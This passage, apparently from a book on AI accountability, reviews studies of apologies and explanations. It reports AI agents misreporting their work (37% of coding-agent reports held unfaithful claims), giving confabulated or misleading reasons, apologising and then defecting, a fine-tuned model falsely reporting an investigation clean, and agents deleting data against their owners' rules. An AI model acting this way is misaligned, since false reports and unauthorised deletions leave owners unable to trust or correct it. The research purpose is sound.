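After the game, participants rated their trust in Echo from 1 to 7. Those who had heard about the wrong button gave it 3.54 if it had apologised and 2.73 if it had denied pushing the button, which fits their behaviour. The ratings from those who had heard Echo celebrate did not fit their behaviour. The denial doubled their rate of retaliation, but they trusted Echo slightly more after the denial than after the apology. This difference in trust was not statistically significant. They also agreed more strongly that Echo had lied to them if it had apologised (6.50 out of 7) than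 if it had denied the act (5.05). The apology may have reminded them of the broken promise, because in it Echo said that it had immobilised them after promising not to.

A study that collected only ratings would therefore have found that denial did no harm after a deliberate breach, consistent with Kim's results for the accountant. Sebo and colleagues suggest that retaliation was an immediate reaction, while the questionnaire recorded a calmer judgement. Participants had also played six more rounds between the first chance to retaliate and the questionnaire, and in one of them Echo had a power-up and chose not to immobilise them. The effect on behaviour had also faded by the second and third chances, when Echo's delight no longer made retaliation more likely.

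Sparing Echo was only a weak form of cooperation, because immobilising it earned participants about 32 points less on average than blasting asteroids. Participants who wanted to win therefore had a reason to spare Echo whether or not they forgave it. Participants' own promises were also closely related to their behaviour. Of the 20 who said they had promised not to immobilise Echo, 90% never did, compared with 52% of the others, although people who make such promises may simply be more trusting.

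Studies of less hostile encounters show similar gaps. In an online experiment described by TU Dortmund, 261 people used conversational agents that failed and then tried to repair the damage. Human-like replies, such as apologies, restored stated trust about as well as explanations of how the system had reached its output, but more people kept using the agent after the explanations. An explanation may help users judge when the system will fail again, which an apology doesn't do.

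*Comparing Trust Development in Human and Robot Collaboration* (Guo, 2026) found a gap between how much people thought a robot cared about them and how willing they were to rely on it, even though a questionnaire measured both. Participants built block structures with a human or a robot teammate that made one mistake, then apologised, explained and promised to do better. Afterwards, their ratings of how much the two teammates cared about them were closer than at the start, but they were less willing to rely on the robot again than on the human.

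### Language models that apologise and then choose

In *From Apology to Action*, Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues (2026) mainly study whether the party that apologises goes on to cooperate. Between August and October 2026, they had four language models play a prisoner's dilemma, each against a copy of itself: Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Mistral Large 3.

The researchers told each pair of agents the outcome of a round that the agents hadn't actually played: both had cooperated, both had defected, or one had defected while the other cooperated. Each agent then decided whether to apologise and, if it did, wrote a message of up to 30 words. It also chose a reason from a list that included remorse, repairing trust, strategic benefit, politeness and having no responsibility. In a separate prompt the researchers showed both agents these decisions, messages and reasons, and asked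 each for its next move.

The researchers used three sets of penalties, including the one in the example with Ana and Ruth. In most games they also told the agents about an earlier round and who had apologised in it. They ran every combination ten times. Together with a later experiment on compensation, these runs produced 8,640 game records.

GPT-5.5 and Gemini apologised almost every time they had defected and seldom otherwise. Claude apologised less consistently, depending heavily on what had happened in the earlier round. After defecting against a cooperating partner, it apologised in about 70% of games if both agents had apologised in that earlier round, but in just 23% if only Claude had. Mistral apologised nearly every time its partner had defected against it, even though it had done nothing wrong.

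These are the next moves after an agent had defected against a cooperating partner:

| Model | Did the agent apologise? | Agent then cooperated | Partner then cooperated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Yes | 73% | 76% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | No | 41% | 46% |
| GPT-5.5 | Yes | 96% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Yes | 99% | 46% |
| Mistral Large 3 | Yes | 48% | 21% |

An apology from Claude was a useful sign that it would cooperate. GPT-5.5 and Gemini apologised so regularly that there is no meaningful comparison with games in which they didn't, but they nearly always cooperated afterwards. Their partners still often defected. A partner that has just received 10 penalty points may be retaliating for one round before it resumes cooperation, or it may not believe the apology. The experiment ended after one move, so the results can't distinguish between these explanations.

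After both agents had defected, Mistral cooperated less often if it apologised (49% of games) than if it didn't (94%). Claude cooperated more often if it apologised (79%) than if it didn't (51%).

An agent's stated reason predicted cooperation no better. When a Claude agent had defected and gave repairing trust as its reason, both agents cooperated in about 74% of the next rounds. When a Mistral agent did the same, both cooperated in only about 23% and both defected in about 49%. These figures come from the games in which the agents knew about an earlier round.

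### Apologising for the wrong move

Some of these failures may come from confusion rather than bad faith. The prompts called defection "Option A" and cooperation "Option B", and several agents mixed them up. After a round in which both agents had cooperated, one Claude agent suggested "cooperating with mutual OptionA next round".

An agent that mistakes Option A for cooperation would apologise after choosing B and then choose A to make amends. Some of Claude's results fit this pattern. When Claude had cooperated and its partner had defected, it cooperated less often if it apologised (48%) than if it did not (68%). In the compensation experiment, it apologised 13 times for rounds in which it had cooperated, and both agents then defected every time.

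The same confusion could explain part of the gap between 73% and 41%. A Claude agent that mistook its defection for cooperation would see no reason to apologise, and might defect again for the same reason. An apology would then be evidence that the agent had understood the game, rather than a cause of its cooperation. Ufeoshi and colleagues leave open whether such mismatches come from misreading the game, trying to influence the partner, or choosing a move that doesn't follow from the message.

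In the compensation experiment, after its partner had defected against it, Mistral wrote that it regretted its choice and wanted to rebuild trust. It then defected in all 30 games, while its partner cooperated in 21. The stated regret may also have been about failing to defect earlier. A person who had cooperated and lost 10 points might say that she regretted her choice and mean that she wished she had defected, so a listener could misread an apology without asking which act it refers to.

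### Apologies with compensation

In the compensation experiment, an agent that apologised could also take over some of its partner's penalty points. No model took over any points after a round in which it had cooperated. Each model had 30 chances to take over points after defecting against a cooperating partner.

| Model | Times it paid | Average payment | Payer then cooperated | Partner then cooperated |
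|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 14 | 3.7 | 36% | 43% |
| GPT-5.5 | 29 | 4.4 | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8 | 5.0 | 100% | 100% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 30 | 3.5 | 60% | 3% |

Gemini's games are the best evidence here that payment might persuade the partner to cooperate. Gemini cooperated after every apology it made, but its partner cooperated after all 8 paid apologies and only 4 of the 22 unpaid ones. A payment of 5 points splits the 10-point penalty equally, and one Gemini agent gave that as the reason for its payment. But Gemini chose when to pay, so the games with payments may have differed in other ways, such as what the agents wrote.

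With Claude, by contrast, both agents cooperated less often after paid apologies (3 of 14) than after unpaid ones (9 of 16). Mistral was the only model to pay after both agents had defected. It paid every time, an average of 2 points, but both agents defected again in 21 of the 30 games. The two copies of Mistral had matching prompts, so they probably paid the same amount, and the payments would then have cancelled out.

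A payment is informative only if it exceeds what an exploiter would gain from being forgiven, which helps explain why payment was an unreliable sign. An exploiter that was sure of forgiveness would gain 6 points in the next round under one set of penalties and 8 under the other two. The average payments were all smaller than these gains, so an exploiter could have made them and still gained points overall.

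The condition also assumes that whoever takes a loss minds it. Uber loses money when a customer uses a coupon, but the 5 penalty points a language model accepts are only a number in a prompt. The model's instructions may lead it to treat that number as a loss, but the experiment can't show to what extent it does. If a company compensates a user for what its agent did, the company bears the cost, and the compensation can show at most how much the company values that user's business.

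### What the design leaves untested

The agents in these games chose whether to apologise, so the results show which moves went with apologies, not what the apologies caused. An apology could have affected the agent's own next move, because the prompt for that move contained it. The researchers wrote that prompt separately, so they could insert an apology into some prompts at random and measure its effect on both the speaker and the listener.

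Pairing each model with a copy of itself creates another difficulty. Two copies may cooperate because they share a habit, even if their messages have no effect. They may also share a tendency to forgive or retaliate. In the compensation experiment, GPT-5.5 defected in only 2 of the 60 games in which its partner had just defected against it, while Mistral did so in 59. GPT-5.5's apologies may have worked largely because another copy of GPT-5.5 received them. Mistral might respond very differently to the same apology, and a person might respond differently from both.

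The experiment also doesn't compare excuses with justifications. The reasons on the list explain why an agent apologised, not why it defected. Some agents defended the defection in their messages. One Claude agent, for example, wrote that it had chosen Option A "to balance things out" after the previous round, a justification, and both agents then defected. The researchers didn't sort the messages by type of account. Even if they had, any reason an agent gave for the defection would be a reason for a choice it had never made, because the researchers had assigned the defection to it.

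## How often agents misreport why they acted, and whether people notice

Some of the agents in Ufeoshi's games defended a defection that the researchers had assigned to them. People also give reasons for choices they never made. In a 2005 study of what psychologists call choice blindness, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed participants pairs of photographed faces and asked them to pick the more attractive one. They then handed over the chosen photograph and asked for the reasons, but on some trials they used sleight of hand to substitute the rejected one. Participants detected at most about a quarter of the swaps. When they missed a swap, they explained why they preferred a face they had turned down, and some cited details that only that face had, such as earrings.

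### Plausible reasons and real causes

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) summarises older experiments in which people confidently gave reasons for their choices that were demonstrably not the causes. Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described the best-known example in 1977. Fifty-two passers-by chose the best of four pairs of stockings laid out in a row. The pairs were identical, but 40% chose the pair on the far right and only 12% the pair on the far left. When the experimenters asked why, people mentioned qualities such as the knit or the workmanship. Nobody mentioned the position, and nearly everyone denied that it could have mattered.

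These people weren't lying. The pair on the right may really have seemed better made to them, but they didn't know why. Nisbett and Wilson thought that people explain such choices using common beliefs about what makes stockings good, which an onlooker could use equally well. If so, an onlooker's guess at someone's reasons should be about as useful as that person's own explanation.

In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues found that language models also give explanations that leave out what influenced their answers. They gave models worked examples in which the right answer was always option A, then asked a new question. The models leaned towards A, but explained their answers with arguments about the question and did not mention the pattern. *Agentic Large Language Models* reports that in later tests, models used hints planted in the prompt but acknowledged them in their reasoning only a minority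 of the time.

Such tests show that a model can misstate its reasons, but not how often it does so in ordinary use, because the researchers set a trap each time. They also work only on models that fall for the trap, which newer models seldom do.

### Predicting the next answer

In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) evaluated a model's explanations without setting a trap for the model. They reasoned that if an explanation states the criteria the model actually used, it should help an observer predict what the model will do in a similar case.

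For example, a model is given a short description of a patient, answers whether the patient has heart disease, and explains its answer. A second model, the predictor, is given the question and the answer, along with a description of another patient who differs in one or two details. It predicts the first model's answer about the new patient, once without the explanation and once with it. The researchers then put the new question to the first model and check both predictions against its answer.

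They call their measure normalized simulatability gain, or NSG:

NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without explanation) ÷ (1 − accuracy without explanation)

The numerator is the improvement that the explanations bring, and the denominator is the largest improvement possible. Suppose predictors get 70 of 100 answers right without the explanations and 79 right with them. The explanations have added 9 correct predictions out of a possible 30, so the NSG is 30%. If the explanations had instead reduced the number of correct answers to 64, the NSG would be −20%, and the predictors would have done better to ignore them.

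Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, on 7,000 pairs of questions from seven datasets on subjects such as diabetes, staff turnover, income and moral dilemmas. Averaged over five predictors, every model's explanations reduced the predictors' mistakes, by 11% to 37% depending on the model.

No explanation could close the whole remaining gap, because models sometimes give different answers to the same question. But this inconsistency accounts for less than half of the gap. For one of the Qwen models, a predictor that always chose the model's most common answer would have reached 78%, while the model's explanations reached 36%. For one of the Gemma models, the figures were 91% and 35%.

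The effect also varied widely by subject. Explanations closed 43% of the gap on diabetes but only 6% on moral dilemmas. The second figure is discouraging for agents' accounts of their actions, because an agent that has broken a rule usually has to explain a choice between competing obligations, which is more like a moral dilemma than a diagnosis.

Some explanations misled the predictors. Depending on the model, all five predictors guessed wrong after reading between 5% and 15% of the explanations. The rate was highest for the smallest Qwen model and about 6% to 9% for the leading commercial models. In one case, GPT-5.2 explained its choice in a moral dilemma with a principle that it broke when the details changed. In the questions about income, misleading explanations were more common when the two people differed in education or occupation than when they differed in sex or race. Mayne and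 colleagues conclude that the models mostly had trouble putting complicated criteria into words, and were not hiding a prejudice. If they are right, these explanations are closer to confabulation than to lying.

### What the measure leaves out

NSG suits the listener's purpose in one respect, because it scores an explanation higher for improving predictions. Ruth wants to know why Ana was late mainly to predict whether it will happen again.

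But an explanation can improve predictions and still name the wrong cause. Suppose Ana says she always underestimates how long the drive takes, when in fact she hates leaving parties. Ruth will correctly expect more late returns after parties, so the explanation is good by this measure. Ruth would go wrong only if she acted on it, for example by giving Ana accurate journey times. The owner of an agent often does act on its explanation, because he wants to fix the fault as well as predict it.

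The measure also requires many similar cases to predict. Mayne and colleagues could find thousands of patients who differed in a detail or two, but no such set of cases exists for the incident in which PocketOS lost its data.

Above all, the models in this experiment gave one of two possible answers to a short description. An agent that deletes a database has typically read files, run commands, met errors and changed its approach before the command that did the damage, and to explain itself it has to pick out which of these mattered. Mayne and colleagues say that extending the measure even to free text is an open problem. Their models also had no evident reason to distort their answers, while an agent replying to a furious owner has the accusation in its context. So the figure of 5% to 15% is not an estimate of how often agents give misleading accounts of broken rules, and the real rate could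 be much higher.

### What an outsider could have written

Mayne and colleagues also ran the comparison that Nisbett and Wilson's theory suggests. They replaced each model's explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. The second model had the question and the answer, but no access to whatever had produced the first model's answer.

| Model family | NSG with the model's own explanation | NSG with an outside model's explanation |
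|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

In every family, the model's own explanations did better than the outside model's, even when the outside model was stronger. Some of this advantage may come from the reasoning that a model writes before answering, which the outside model did not see. But the Gemma models, which write no such reasoning, also had a small advantage. Mayne and colleagues take this as evidence that models have information about themselves that outsiders do not.

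But the advantage is small. In each family, the outsider's explanation helped roughly nine-tenths as much as the model's own. As with the stockings, any competent reader would have guessed most of what these explanations conveyed from the question and the answer. An owner who wants to know why an agent ran a command could probably get much of the same help by showing the log to a different model and asking what happened.

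*Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua et al., 2024) had earlier found a larger advantage on a simpler task. The researchers trained models to answer questions about their own hypothetical behaviour, such as whether their reply to a given prompt would be an even number. After training, Llama 70B predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time. GPT-4o, a more capable model trained on the same facts about Llama, predicted Llama's behaviour correctly only 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o also predicted itself better than Llama could. When further training changed GPT-4o's behaviour, its predictions tended to follow the change, although nobody had told it what the change was.

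The advantage disappeared on questions more like those an agent faces when it explains its actions. Models could not usefully predict features of longer replies, such as the name of the main character in a story they would write. They also had no special insight into whether they would abandon an answer when asked "Are you sure?" Llama predicted this about itself with 74.5% accuracy, and GPT-4o predicted it about Llama with 76.5%. If these results carry over to agents, William Baude's agent would have been no better than a bystander at telling whether his anger had changed its account.

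*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) mentions a further objection to such comparisons. Song and colleagues found that models predict each other better the more similar they are, and that a model predicts itself no better than this similarity would suggest. A model might therefore predict itself well because it is most similar to itself, without examining its internal states.

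### Reports about internal states

Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, tested introspection more directly by changing a model's internal state and asking the model about it. As a language model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. Lindsey recorded the pattern of activations that goes with a concept, added it to the activations during an unrelated conversation, and asked whether the model noticed an injected thought. Claude Opus 4.1 detected and correctly named the concept in only about 20% of trials under the best conditions. But it never reported an injection in 100 trials without one, so the ability is real.

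Another of Lindsey's experiments comes close to asking an agent to explain what it did. The model read a sentence and had to reply with the first word that came to mind, but Lindsey replaced its reply with an unrelated word, such as "bread". Lindsey then asked whether it had meant to say that or had said it by accident. The model usually called it an accident, which was true. But if Lindsey had added the pattern for "bread" to the model's activations while it read the sentence, the model was more likely to say it had meant the word, and it made up a reason why bread had come to mind. Adding the pattern after the forced word had no such effect.

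So the model's answer about its intention depended on a record of its earlier state, which Lindsey had tampered with, but its reason for the intention had no such basis. Similarly, when an agent says "I meant to delete the folder because...", the stated intention could rest on some trace of what preceded the command while the reason is guesswork. In *From Plausible to Actionable*, Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) argue that language models have no access to the processes behind their outputs. Lindsey's results suggest that this is too strong, though an owner could not tell from the wording which parts of an agent's account drew on such access.

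A state can also alter what a model does without appearing in its reports. In *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026), researchers injected a pattern associated with pain. It changed the model's behaviour, and the researchers could still detect it at the point where the model formed its answer. Yet only one of their ways of asking produced more reports of pain than the control conditions did, and the excess was 2.2 percentage points. The information was there, since they could train the model to name the state without error. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) reports a more hopeful result. Models trained for long enough on decisions for fictitious characters began to report their learned preferences accurately, without being trained to report them.

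Models may also report a change of state when nothing relevant has changed. In *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance*, Szeider (2026) had four models submit data to a system that rejected every submission for a new reason. With every action, the model had to describe its state and rate its distress from 1 to 7. In some runs, it also had a tool that supposedly cleared internal buffers and restored equilibrium but only returned a message saying the reset was complete.

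After using this tool, the models rated their distress 1.17 points lower on average, although none completed the task. In one example, Claude Opus 4.5 went from "frustrated" to "cautiously optimistic". In other runs, a tool that only checked the system's status had a much smaller effect. The first tool's description was enough to lower the ratings, even when its reply was neutral. In two of the four models, the ratings still fell when the models were told to ignore such language and rate only whether submissions were succeeding.

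Szeider allows that the models may have been accurately reporting some state that the description altered, but either way, the ratings depended on the wording around the task, not on how the task was going. The models were describing states rather than explaining actions, but explanations of actions often cite states as causes. Jason Lemkin's warnings in capital letters could similarly have made the Replit agent more likely to say it "panicked", whatever had led to the deletion.

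### Reasons that change with training and prompts

The kind of reason a model gives also depends on how it was trained. In *Follow the Norm*, Nguyen, Kok-Shun and colleagues (2026) trained one version of each of three small open models on everyday rules about fairness and another on inverted, self-interested versions of those rules. They gave the original and trained models 100 dilemmas and had them choose an action and justify it. In one, an auditor had discovered that executives interfered in an investigation. The original LLaMA model chose to reveal this, citing transparency. The version trained on inverted rules reported that the investigation had found no issues, "to maintain confidentiality and avoid reputational damage".

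Two researchers sorted a sample of the reasons without knowing which version had written them. The original LLaMA appealed to safety rules in 40% of cases and to moral principles in another 40%. The version with inverted rules gave self-interested reasons in 85%. But a system prompt, a deployer's standing instructions, could override the training. When the prompt called for honesty and fairness, every sampled reason from all three LLaMA versions, including the one with inverted rules, appealed to moral principle. When it called for the opposite, the original model gave self-interested reasons 85% of the time.

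Each percentage is based on about 20 responses, and the effect varied between models. Qwen was less affected by the inverted training and still gave mostly moral reasons. The study also doesn't show that any of the reasons were false. Training and prompts may have changed what the models chose as well as how they defended it, in which case a new reason could accurately explain the new choice.

Still, the result limits what an owner can learn from the tone of an account. If an agent defends breaking an instruction by appealing to fairness, it may be drawing on a line in the system prompt that the owner has never seen. Under another company's prompt, the same agent might defend the same action as protecting the user's reputation. Automated judges also gave the versions with inverted rules the highest scores for stating an explicit position and keeping to it, even though those versions were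 wrong more often by the study's standard.

### What coding agents report about their own work

Two studies have compared agents' reports with logs from real use. Both used SWE-chat, a public collection of conversations between software developers and coding agents. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) checked 435 reports written by coding agents. They counted a claim as unfaithful if the log contradicted it or if it went beyond what the log could support. They found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 reports (37%).

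Few of the reported examples involve invented work. In one, an agent merged some changes, ran 225 tests that all passed, and reported "Done", but it had sent the result to the wrong place. In another, an agent told a developer that a fix had reached the live service and that the service was running well. The service was running well, but it was still using the old version, without the fix.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, found that across 5,115 sessions, agents' reports mentioned on average about one in eleven of their actions. Some omission is reasonable, since a typical session had 59 actions and a report that listed them all would be useless. When agents followed the plan they announced at the start, their reports matched what they had done. When they departed from it, their reports tended to resemble the plan more than the log of their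 actions, and this tendency was stronger the further they departed.

The measure is coarse, because it sorts all actions into six types and a typical report makes only four claims. But the pattern is familiar from human excuses. A person who set out to check the doors and was interrupted may sincerely remember having checked them. An agent that reports what it planned as what it did may also give the plan's purpose as its reason for acting, even for a command that had nothing to do with the plan.

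Neither study measured how often agents are wrong about *why* they acted. The 37% covers claims about what an agent did, what its checks found and whether its work succeeded. Some of the faulty claims that Yang and colleagues collected were about causes, but they explained the software's behavior, not the agent's. One agent, for example, blamed an audio component for a silence without having traced the problem to any component. The best available evidence on agents' reasons comes from much simpler tasks, because no one has yet rerun agents at work with the supposed cause removed.

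### How people find out

Users in SWE-chat often caught a false claim by trying to use the work. One agent reported that it had repaired a database's setup and that the missing tables would now exist, and nothing in the report's wording suggested a problem. The developer restarted the server, got the same errors, and complained. The agent then discovered that its repair threw away every instruction it was supposed to run.

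Yang and colleagues found that sorting out a challenged claim took the user an average of 4.3 further messages. Users expressed dissatisfaction in 40% of their messages in these episodes, compared with 18% in other sessions, and they often remained dissatisfied after the first complaint. Because the researchers found these episodes by looking for users' challenges, their data exclude false claims that nobody challenged. Another result suggests there may be many of these. GPT-6 Astra caught about 60% of unfaithful claims when the researchers gave it the report and the full log and asked it to look for them, and a developer who reads only the report has much less to go on.

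A false reason is harder to catch than a false result because using the agent's work doesn't test the reason. If an agent reports that tests pass when they don't, the software will eventually fail. But if it blames its own carelessness for deleting a folder when the cause was a faulty tool, nothing exposes the false reason until the tool deletes another folder. Meanwhile, the owner can judge the reason only by how believable it sounds.

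People react to reasons that sound wrong. In an experiment by Lebrun and colleagues, 292 Americans read about a human or a robot that offered them a cookie, sometimes with two dollars for eating it. The human or robot explained that it had cookies left over after eating with friends. On a seven-point plausibility scale, participants rated this explanation 5.5 when it came from a human and 2.8 when it came from a robot. The less plausible they found it, the more they suspected bad intentions, the less they trusted the speaker, and the less likely they were to take the cookie. Their trust in the speaker's competence fell as much as their trust in its morals.

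Lebrun and colleagues measured plausibility but did not vary it separately, so people who were already suspicious may have rated the explanation as less plausible. The experiment also involved the offer of a cookie, not a broken rule. Still, it suggests that people check whether a reason suits the speaker. Robots don't eat, so a robot with leftover cookies arouses suspicion. Readers reasonably made the same check when they asked how the Replit agent, a program, could panic. But PocketOS's agent gave a login mismatch as its reason, which suits a program and would pass the check whether or not it was the cause.

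Listeners may also supply a false reason for an agent's behavior themselves. In *Lying About Lying*, Rogers, Webber and Howard (2023) had people drive a simulated car to a hospital in an emergency. A robot assistant told them that it had detected police ahead and that they should keep to the speed limit. At the end they learned that there had been no police, and the robot gave one of several replies. No apology fully restored trust, but a bare "I am sorry" did better than apologies that admitted the deception. The researchers suggested that people assume a robot's false statement is a malfunction, and that the bare apology did not correct this assumption. Among the replies that admitted the deception, the most effective explained that the robot had feared they would drive recklessly.

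The result suggests that listeners may not reward candour. It resembles Kim's finding that an accountant did better by denying fraud than by confessing to it, although the robot here didn't need to deny anything.

### Why plausibility does not expose a fluent confabulation

An account sounds plausible when it names a cause that usually leads to that kind of event. A language model can easily name such a cause and add real details from the session. The listener judges the account by the same common beliefs the model drew on, so the listener's agreement is weak evidence about what caused the particular event, just as an onlooker's agreement that people chose the stockings for their knit would have been.

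Judging an agent's accounts by their plausibility can do little to separate true ones from confabulated ones. In a hypothetical example, 60 of every 100 accounts name the real cause and 40 are confabulated. If the agent's owner finds 90% of the true accounts and 85% of the confabulated ones plausible, and accepts those, he accepts 54 true accounts and 34 false ones. About 61% of the accounts he accepts are true, compared with 60% if he had accepted them all.

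He could do even worse. Real causes are sometimes odd, like the voices that Scott and Lyman's secretary truthfully reported, while confabulated causes will usually be ordinary. If he therefore accepts 80% of the true accounts and 90% of the confabulated ones, the share of true accounts among those he believes falls to 57%.

Herrewijnen and colleagues cite two studies from 2026 in which people often found a model's explanation persuasive even though its answer was wrong. They also point out that expertise matters, since a doctor may spot an error in a medical explanation that impresses a patient. Expertise helps people check claims about medicine or software more than claims about why a model acted as it did on one occasion. A database engineer can tell that a mismatched login doesn't normally require deleting a storage volume, but she can't tell from that whether the mismatch led the agent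 to delete one.

People who judge an explanation by how plausible it sounds will also tend to prefer simple accounts of complicated failures. Someone who has never heard of directory junctions would find "I was careless" a much more believable explanation for the loss of 48,218 files than the real one.

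## What confabulation does to the distinction between excuse and justification

An owner who can't tell an agent's true reasons from its confabulated ones can still use part of its account, because a false claim about why the agent acted doesn't make its other claims false.

Suppose Joan runs an online shop and lets an agent manage the server, but requires the agent to ask before deleting anything. One night it deletes a folder of old logs without asking. It might excuse itself by writing that the rule had dropped out of its context when the harness shortened a long session. Or it might justify the deletion by writing that the disk was nearly full and the shop was about to stop taking orders.

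### The claims in each account

| Account | Claim | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Excuse | The deletion was wrong | The rule and the list of commands |
| Excuse | The rule was missing from the agent's context | A full record of the session |
| Excuse | With the rule in its context, the agent would have asked | Running the agent again with the rule restored |
| Justification | The disk was nearly full | The server's own records |
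| Justification | A nearly full disk made it right to delete the logs without asking | An argument that anyone can join |
| Justification | The agent deleted the logs for that reason | Running the agent again with an emptier disk |

The excuse depends on facts about the agent. If the rule was in its context all along, the excuse fails, and Joan is left with an admission that the deletion was wrong, which she already knew. The excuse also fails if the rule was missing but the agent would have deleted the folder anyway. Ruth can't look up what Ana knew at six o'clock, but Joan may have a saved copy of everything in the agent's context. However, a rule can be in the context without influencing the next command.

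When an agent's excuse turns out to be false, there may still be a better one. If the agent blames its own carelessness for a deletion that a faulty tool caused, Joan can reject that explanation and still excuse the agent because the tool was at fault.

The justification claims that the disk was full, that this was a good enough reason to delete the logs without asking, and that the agent deleted them for this reason. Joan can check the first claim against the disk figures and argue about the second with a colleague. Only the third is about the agent's workings, and it can be false even if the other two are true.

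Philosophers describe this gap by distinguishing normative reasons, which count in favour of an act, from motivating reasons, which are the considerations that led someone to do it. *Justifiability and AI* (Babic, Cohen and Savulescu, 2026) gives the example of John, who suspects he has a blood-borne disease and donates blood to get it tested. John has a motivating reason but not a good normative one, because his doctor could test him without putting anyone else at risk. An agent that confabulates a justification may be in the opposite position, with a good normative reason that did not motivate it.

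Four conclusions seem possible. A confabulated justification might still hold, because it depends only on whether the reason is a good one. It might still work as an argument but give the listener no reason for trust. The distinction between excuses and justifications might no longer hold, since a model can write either one about the same act. Or confabulation might change nothing, because accounts never had to be true.

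### Whether a good reason is enough

Babic and colleagues defend the view that a good reason is enough. They criticise software that explains a complex model's decision afterwards by fitting a much simpler model to the complex model's behaviour around a single case. If a bank's model refuses Steve a loan, the software might report that he would have got it with a higher income. But the simple model approximates the complex one only near Steve's case, and its weights would be different for the next applicant. Babic and colleagues call the result a rationalisation, because it is offered as a motivating reason but isn't one. They would rather ask for a justification, which only has to give normative reasons. In their view, people can trust a model that is reliable and justifiable even if nobody can explain it.

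Their main analogy is a court of appeal. An appeals judge asks whether the reasons in a trial judge's written opinion are sound. She normally sets aside any suspicion that the trial judge, a former prosecutor, simply favours the police, though she would not ignore evidence of a bribe. Even the trial judge may not know her own real reasons.

They apply the same approach to a queue for kidneys. Tom, a Black patient, is 57th out of 100. The first 50 places have gone to white patients in their fifties who are in poor health, and the rest to healthy Black patients in their twenties. People can judge whether this is fair without knowing how the model works internally. They can compare the patients' need, chances of surviving the operation and years of life to be gained, and can insist that race should never count. They might also ask whether the queue came from a neutral procedure, such as a lottery.

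This is good advice for one of Joan's decisions. She needs to know whether the deletion was right, partly to decide whether to change the rule, and the agent's motive doesn't affect whether it was right. The argument about the full disk is equally good whether it comes from the agent or from a colleague who reads the log the next morning.

But then the agent's own account has no special standing. Babic and colleagues think that people should generally write justifications themselves, because facts alone don't determine which values should come first. They accept that a decision-maker can invent a false justification, but still want justifications because other people can challenge them.

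The argument is less convincing about trust. An appeals judge decides whether one ruling should stand, but someone deciding whether to promote the trial judge would want to know if that judge favours the police, because that would affect future cases. Joan has to make both kinds of decision, since she must judge the deletion and decide what the agent may do tomorrow. Babic and colleagues also make reliability a condition of trust, and Joan has reason to doubt the reliability of an agent that has just broken a rule.

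They recognise that people ask about motives to decide whom to trust in future. They answer that machines have no readily discernible motives and are "only useful or not useful". But Joan still has to predict when the agent will be useful, and knowing what led to the deletion would help.

Babic and colleagues give an example that seems to count against them. A child throws a rock at a window, and the parent doesn't want to hear how the child's arm moved but asks, "why did you think that throwing the rock at the window was acceptable?" Babic and colleagues take this as a request for normative reasons, but the parent is asking what the child was thinking. If an older sister came home later and thought of an excellent defence, the parent's question would still be unanswered.

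### The actor who did not know

Criminal lawyers have long argued about people who had a good reason to act but didn't know it. In an English case from 1850, a constable named Dadson was guarding a wood against thieves when he shot Waters, who was running away with stolen wood. The law allowed an officer to shoot an escaping felon, and Waters was a felon because he had earlier convictions for stealing wood. But Dadson did not know about the convictions, so the judges held that he was not justified in firing.

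Robinson (1996), in *Competing Theories of Justification*, contrasts two ways of deciding such a case. On a "deeds" theory, which Robinson favours, an act is justified if it was the right thing to do in the circumstances, whatever the actor knew. On a "reasons" theory, justification depends on the actor's reasons. Dadson's shot was justified on the first theory but not the second. Edwards (2023), in *Justification and Motivation*, examines a version of the reasons theory on which people are justified if and only if they act for the right reasons, and notes that its supporters disagree about which reasons are the right kind.

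The legal scholars George Fletcher and Paul Robinson debated the question in the 1970s, and their successors have not settled it. *Unwitting Justification* (2019) gives a starker example. A man is about to shoot his rival, Jones. Jones, who hasn't noticed, decides at that moment to kill the man, and does. He has saved his own life without knowing it was in danger. Under the Model Penal Code, a model for American criminal law, Jones is guilty of at least attempted murder, but scholars disagree about whether he is also guilty of murder.

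Jones is therefore still open to blame, whichever side is right. He would have killed his rival even if the rival had been unarmed, so his neighbours have as much to fear from him as from any other attempted murderer. They may be glad that the attacker failed but still not want Jones to own a gun.

Joan's agent may have acted as Jones did. Suppose it was tidying up and would have deleted the old logs however much space was left, but the disk happened to be nearly full, and the deletion kept the shop open. The deletion was justified on a deeds theory. If Joan later asks why it deleted the logs, the agent can find the disk figure in the session record and give that as its reason. A human defendant would have to learn the justifying facts before he could falsely claim to have acted on them, but the agent may already have them in its context.

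Robinson argues that a deeds theory helps the public know which conduct the law allows. Joan could likewise use the theory to write a better rule, perhaps one that lets the agent delete logs more than a year old when the disk is 95% full. But to predict whether the agent will follow the new rule, she needs to know what led it to break the old one.

### A principle that did not predict the next choice

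The hospital story reassured Ruth because it suggested that future delays would mostly be for good causes. Suppose Ana really drove a sick man to hospital, but met him at half past eight, when she was already late because she had been enjoying a party. Taking him to hospital was still right, but Ruth should expect Ana to bring the car back late after other parties, so the story should no longer reassure her about lending it.

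Mayne and colleagues found a similar mismatch in GPT-5.2's answers to a moral dilemma. A car would kill four men if it went straight on and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight on, explaining that the numbers were equal and that it would "follow the principle of not taking active measures". When the researchers swapped the sexes, GPT-5.2 chose to swerve into the four men.

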